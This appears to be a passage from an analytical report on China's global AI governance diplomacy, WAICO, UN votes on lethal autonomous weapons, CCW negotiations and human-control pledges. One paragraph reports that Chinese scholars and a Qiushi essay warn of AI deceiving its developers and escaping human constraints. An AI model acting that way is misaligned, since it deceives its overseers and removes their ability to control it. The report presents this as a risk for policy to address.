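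Free models are probably the best evidence for China's claim that it shares its technology. A university or ministry that has downloaded one can run and adapt it without asking Beijing. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although the heads of Chinese labs said the government had not pressed them to close their models. If China imposed such restrictions, it would be withholding technology much as it accuses the United States of doing.

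### The UN as “main channel”

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for a 40-member scientific panel on AI and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. In 2023 China had spoken of discussing an AI institution within the UN framework, but WAICO, the institution it then founded, is outside that framework and runs “alongside rather than within” the UN's work, as Asia Society puts it. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a report by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that in 2025 the BRICS countries, including China, had also opposed fragmented and duplicate AI governance.

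China can cite UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing and called WAICO a “natural development” of the 2023 Initiative. A “main channel” also need not be the only one. Magliveras adds that little of substance has happened at the UN, whose AI initiatives cannot produce binding law, and that this makes projects like WAICO more important. WAICO could also increase China's influence at the UN. Its 38 members hold almost a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, too few to pass anything alone but a useful start if they agree on a position beforehand.

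Washington announced the China-US AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit between the two countries' presidents. On September 28 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether this bilateral arrangement, which seemed closer to the American model, marked a shift in China's position, and whether it could be an effective framework for global governance. Guo replied that China still wants the UN to be the main channel and is willing “at the same time” to talk to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). He called the talks a path toward AI for good globally and part of a stable relationship between the two countries.

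That answer is reasonable, because two countries that fear each other's AI have things to discuss that a meeting of 193 governments would handle badly. Bilateral talks were also not new. In 2024 Zhang was already urging both countries to make good use of their intergovernmental dialogue on AI. But Guo did not answer the reporter's second question, at least in the Global Times account. If Beijing and Washington settle the most dangerous issues between themselves, the developing countries China says it speaks for will learn the result afterwards. The presidents' later statements on human control of military decisions also came out of bilateral diplomacy.

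### What analysts think China wants

Several analysts think China is trying to set the rules for AI. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Beijing has shifted its focus from infrastructure and technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links this ambition to the quality of Chinese models, which are catching up with American ones. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China stands to gain commercially as well as politically, because the spread of Chinese standards would lower barriers for Chinese companies and raise costs for American ones.

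Wong and Fedasiuk argue for a stronger American response, so they have reason to stress the threat. But Yao and colleagues at Fudan, who strongly support China's policy, describe the competition in much the same way. They write that both China and the United States want to establish tests, compliance templates and risk categories at home and then promote them abroad, drawing other countries into their own ecosystems. They also acknowledge that countries often have strategic purposes when they spread rules in a divided world. This admission is better evidence than Wong and Fedasiuk's accusation because it comes from supporters of China's policy.

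Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns of a “tech trap”, in which Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure tie developing countries to China more tightly than its loans did. Malaysia may be an example. Yao and colleagues cite it as a case of “sovereign” AI, and describe a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, that runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Malaysia gains control over its data and a choice that American companies might not offer on the same terms, but it also comes to depend on China for its next generation of chips. Yao and colleagues recognise this danger, and advise China to help countries build their own computing capacity, expertise and local-language models rather than just sell them equipment and run short training courses. WAICO's members could hold China to that standard.

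The motive with the most consistent support in China's own statements is the wish to weaken US export controls. China objected to technological barriers in the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan, and Fu did so in both of his speeches, on development and on international security. Yao and colleagues argue that export controls and technology alliances also narrow the choices of small and medium-sized countries. They may well be right, which would help explain why China's complaint appeals to some outside China.

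Protecting the Communist Party's control at home is harder to establish as a motive, because China presents the relevant rule as a principle for every country. The Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's “social systems and social order”. Many democracies also worry about foreign disinformation, but a government that treats domestic criticism as a threat to social order gains more from such a rule than one that tolerates criticism. Zhang comes close to stating this concern from the Chinese side, accusing the United States of building its values into AI governance and using them to contain China.

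There is also evidence of real concern about risk. Yao and colleagues discuss AI that deceives its developers or escapes their control, and want countries to agree on red lines for loss of control, errors by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids and financial systems. They insist that declaring a system under human control is not enough, because the person in charge may approve its decisions without scrutiny. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Because Party members are a main audience for Qiushi, the essay is somewhat better evidence of worry than a UN speech, although the journal's editors know that foreigners read it too. Such a danger would give China reason to cooperate whether or not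 it saw itself as a responsible major country.

So far this concern has had little effect on the institutions China has built. Dealing with AI's risks is one of WAICO's four stated purposes, but its functions are mostly supplying technology and coordinating policy. Yao and colleagues observe that governments elsewhere have also given safety a lower priority, and that China and the United States both avoid legislating early for fear of holding back their industries.

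## China's military AI commitments and its conduct, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025 China told the UN that it had always engaged in governing military AI “in a responsible manner”, a claim it had not made in its 2021 position paper. The General Assembly had asked governments for their views on military AI other than LAWS, and 31 of them replied. China restated its position in its reply, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), and again on November 27 in a white paper on arms control and a short working paper for CCW members.

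### What China promised in 2025

Most of the April submission repeats the 2021 paper, including the warning against seeking absolute military advantage and the demand that “relevant weapon systems” be under human control. China adds that military AI should respect human dignity and human rights, and proposes a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. But the submission drops China's earlier request that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which was one of the few practical tests of control China had offered. It does not mention LAWS or a treaty.

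*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, has a chapter on “emerging fields” that covers outer space, cyberspace and military AI. In it, China promises that it “does not and will not engage in any AI arms race”. It had made no promise about its own behavior in 2021. In the same sentence, China says it will advance its “military intelligence” in line with global military trends and its own security needs. “Military intelligence” is probably a loose translation of *zhinenghua*, or intelligentization, the Chinese military's term for building AI into its weapons, command and operations. An arms race consists largely of countries responding to each other's weapons, but if the United States fields a new kind of drone swarm and China builds one in response, China can say that it is following global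 military trends.

In the white paper, China also gives preventing “unauthorized actions” as a reason for human control. This concerns whether a weapon does what its commander orders, but a weapon could do exactly that and still kill civilians. China separately says that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law.

In the chapter, China calls a negotiated, legally binding agreement the “fundamental solution” to an arms race in space, and cites the draft treaty that it and Russia submitted in 2008 and updated in 2014. For military AI, it asks only for an inclusive international mechanism and a framework based on broad consensus. The chapter gives no information about China's own AI weapons. In the section on nuclear arms, China argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, and it seems to apply the same idea to AI.

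At the end of the white paper, China promises to “take on its responsibility as a major country”. The working paper, China (2025), similarly claims a “responsible and constructive approach”. Its single paragraph on AI endorses the CCW as the best forum for discussing LAWS and calls for substantive progress as soon as possible, but mentions neither human control nor a binding agreement.

In October 2025, China told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "when the conditions are mature", according to a statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China said states would first have to agree on what LAWS are and which of them to regulate. This position is more cautious than the one it took in 2018, when it said it wanted to negotiate a ban on their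 use.

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, spoke on June 15, 2026, at the first UN exchanges devoted to military AI. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen described the military use of AI as an irreversible trend and called for all relevant weapons to remain under human control “at all times”. That phrase specifies when control must apply, but it doesn't resolve the older questions of which weapons are relevant and what counts as control.

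### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding political statements. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other governments in endorsing a brief Call to Action. China's representative said at the summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the UN.

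About 60 governments endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse it. Its foreign ministry afterwards restated China's general principles without identifying anything in the Blueprint that it objected to. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the final document, according to Reuters. Neither China nor the United States signed it.

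China's preference for the UN may explain some of this. In the white paper, it objects to rules written by “certain country blocs” and says they cannot replace universal norms. But the Hague and Seoul summits were both outside the UN, as is the AI organization China has since founded. The documents also became more detailed, which is probably part of the explanation, although China has not said so.

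### Votes in the General Assembly

At the UN in New York, China has been more cooperative than the United States or Russia, but less cooperative than most other countries. Austria and its partners have sponsored resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2023, when China abstained on the first. The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored separate resolutions on other military uses of AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish institute SIPRI, gives the votes for 2025. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the most recent vote.

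| Date | Resolution | For, against, abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | LAWS (80/57) | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| December 1, 2025 | Military AI (80/58) | 167, 5, 5 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Against |
| October 29, 2026 | LAWS (First Committee draft) | 163, 5, 9 | Abstained | Against | Against |

China almost certainly voted for the military AI resolution, since it could otherwise only have been absent and it had sent a submission under the previous year's version. A yes vote would have committed it to very little. The Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where Shen later spoke.

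The Assembly asked for more in its resolutions on LAWS. In 2025 it called on CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument “with a view to future negotiations”, and in the 2026 draft it asked them to move on to negotiating. China came closest to explaining why it abstained in its October 2025 statement, where it said that the CCW was the right forum and that agreement on definitions and scope had to come first. The demand for prior agreement is the better explanation, because both resolutions left the work to the CCW.

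### Two more years of drafting

On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, the CCW's expert group agreed by consensus on elements of an instrument but left its legal nature open. According to the Japanese report, the group described LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and that may cause death. It excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

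China could have blocked this text but did not, even though the description covers far more weapons than China's own five characteristics, including a drone that selects vehicles by itself and that nobody can recall. However, Bruun and colleagues record that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most governments also wanted to cover weapons that injure people or destroy objects.

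The elements describe lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but that description does not prohibit them. The elements ask states to keep LAWS under responsible human command, to limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and to make it possible to stop them where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

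At the same meeting, China's delegate favored “new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies”, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026). At a later session, China asked for a “mutually acceptable mandate” reached by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. China did not say whether the new rules should be binding.

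Russia stated its position much more clearly. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, stressed the advantages of autonomous weapons, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States welcomed the experts' report but proposed on November 4 that the final product be non-binding. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding document more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Both countries reject a future treaty. China accepts one in principle but has not joined the countries trying to start negotiations.

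Seven of those countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the Seventh Review Conference for 25 days of talks in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol. The conference met in Geneva from November 16 to the night of November 20–21. Its decision, which does not use the word “negotiate”, gave the expert group two more years, with ten days of meetings a year, to draft an instrument by consensus. The group will report in 2028 and recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

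This is some progress, because the group previously had to list elements and must now write the document itself. But the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and said that an overwhelming majority of the states present had favored negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China had asked for a mandate that everyone could accept and got one, but the American proposal would also have met that request if everyone had accepted it.

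### Human control in the talks with Washington

In bilateral talks with the United States, China has gone further on one subject, nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on November 16, 2024, both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account. They signed no joint document, and the understanding has no means of verification. It probably required little change from China, whose nuclear command is highly centralized under the Central Military Commission, according to the white paper.

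The understanding covers the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. China also says in the white paper that it is improving its early warning and rapid response. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human leader with full control of the decision could still start a nuclear war.

Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, two months after their governments had announced an AI dialogue. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of “joint guardrails” without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI “always under human control”. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of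 military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima understanding, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved. China's written phrase is strong but applies to AI in general, and Beijing had already used nearly the same words in its 2023 Initiative. The only evidence that the Shenzhen agreement commits China on military decisions is one American official's account.

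### Intelligentization

None of these statements has visibly slowed the Chinese military's adoption of AI. The military displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that the suppliers included many private companies and universities as well as the traditional state arms makers.

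Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms company Norinco had unveiled a vehicle powered by a DeepSeek model that could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. In patents, research papers and procurement records, Reuters also found plans for robot dogs that scout in packs and for drone swarms that track targets autonomously.

Such records are better evidence of what the military wants than of which systems work. Companies exaggerate, and a parade shows that a machine exists but not what it can do in battle. The evidence also does not prove that China has broken a promise, because it never promised to keep AI out of its weapons. It did pledge to keep humans in control, but an outsider could only show a breach by learning how officers supervise these systems in practice, which China does not disclose.

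### Cover, hedging or restraint

Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, sees China's position mainly as a way to protect its military program, because its narrow ban leaves it free to develop systems that a person only supervises. He calls this a comfortable position with little risk, and notes that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it reviews the legality of new weapons. He predicted that 2026 would bring small concessions on wording and nothing that would challenge the status quo. This was roughly right, but he did not expect China's position to change, and China accepted a much broader description of LAWS than its own.

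China did not endorse the Seoul and A Coruña documents or vote for the LAWS resolutions, though none was binding and it could have supported them all while continuing to develop military AI. A government interested only in its reputation would have done so. China's refusals suggest that its claim to responsibility is more than cover and that it takes even non-binding language seriously enough to avoid some of it, perhaps because it expects others to quote that language later.

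Hedging explains this better. If China joined a CCW protocol and the United States did not, China would give up weapons that its main rival kept. By abstaining, China avoids both the commitment and the embarrassment of opposing it, and remains free to join later if others do. The white paper's promise to follow global military trends also suggests hedging.

China's stated conditions concern definitions and scope, not which other countries must join. The experts met part of the condition on definitions in September 2026, when they agreed on a description of LAWS, but China abstained again eight weeks later. It can fairly answer that the scope of any rules is still open because governments have not agreed on what to prohibit, though its own narrow list of unacceptable weapons is one reason for the lack of agreement.

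China probably also exercises some real restraint, most of all where the Communist Party's authority over its forces is at stake. Leaders who want their orders followed exactly have reason to avoid weapons that could start a conflict without orders, so they have their own motive for wanting human control, regardless of foreign opinion. That motive does much less to protect civilians near a target that a commander has approved.

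Chinese officials reply that the United States is the obstacle. On October 8, 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, told the First Committee that Washington was “obsessed with absolute strategic advantages”. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) quotes Sun as calling American conduct, including double standards and repeated withdrawals from treaties, the “fundamental cause” of the stalemate in arms control. Sun was speaking mostly of nuclear forces and missile defense, but China also applies the argument to AI whenever it asks major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through it.

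The reply is somewhat persuasive on LAWS, because China can't be expected to produce a treaty with a government that opposes having one. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, and then voted against holding even three days of informal exchanges on military AI.

China could take several useful steps without American consent. It could define human control, or publish its military's rules on autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon does. The white paper repeats China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, “at any time and under any circumstances”, whatever other nuclear powers do. None of the three documents from 2025 contains a comparable pledge on AI, such as never to launch a weapon that its operators cannot recall.
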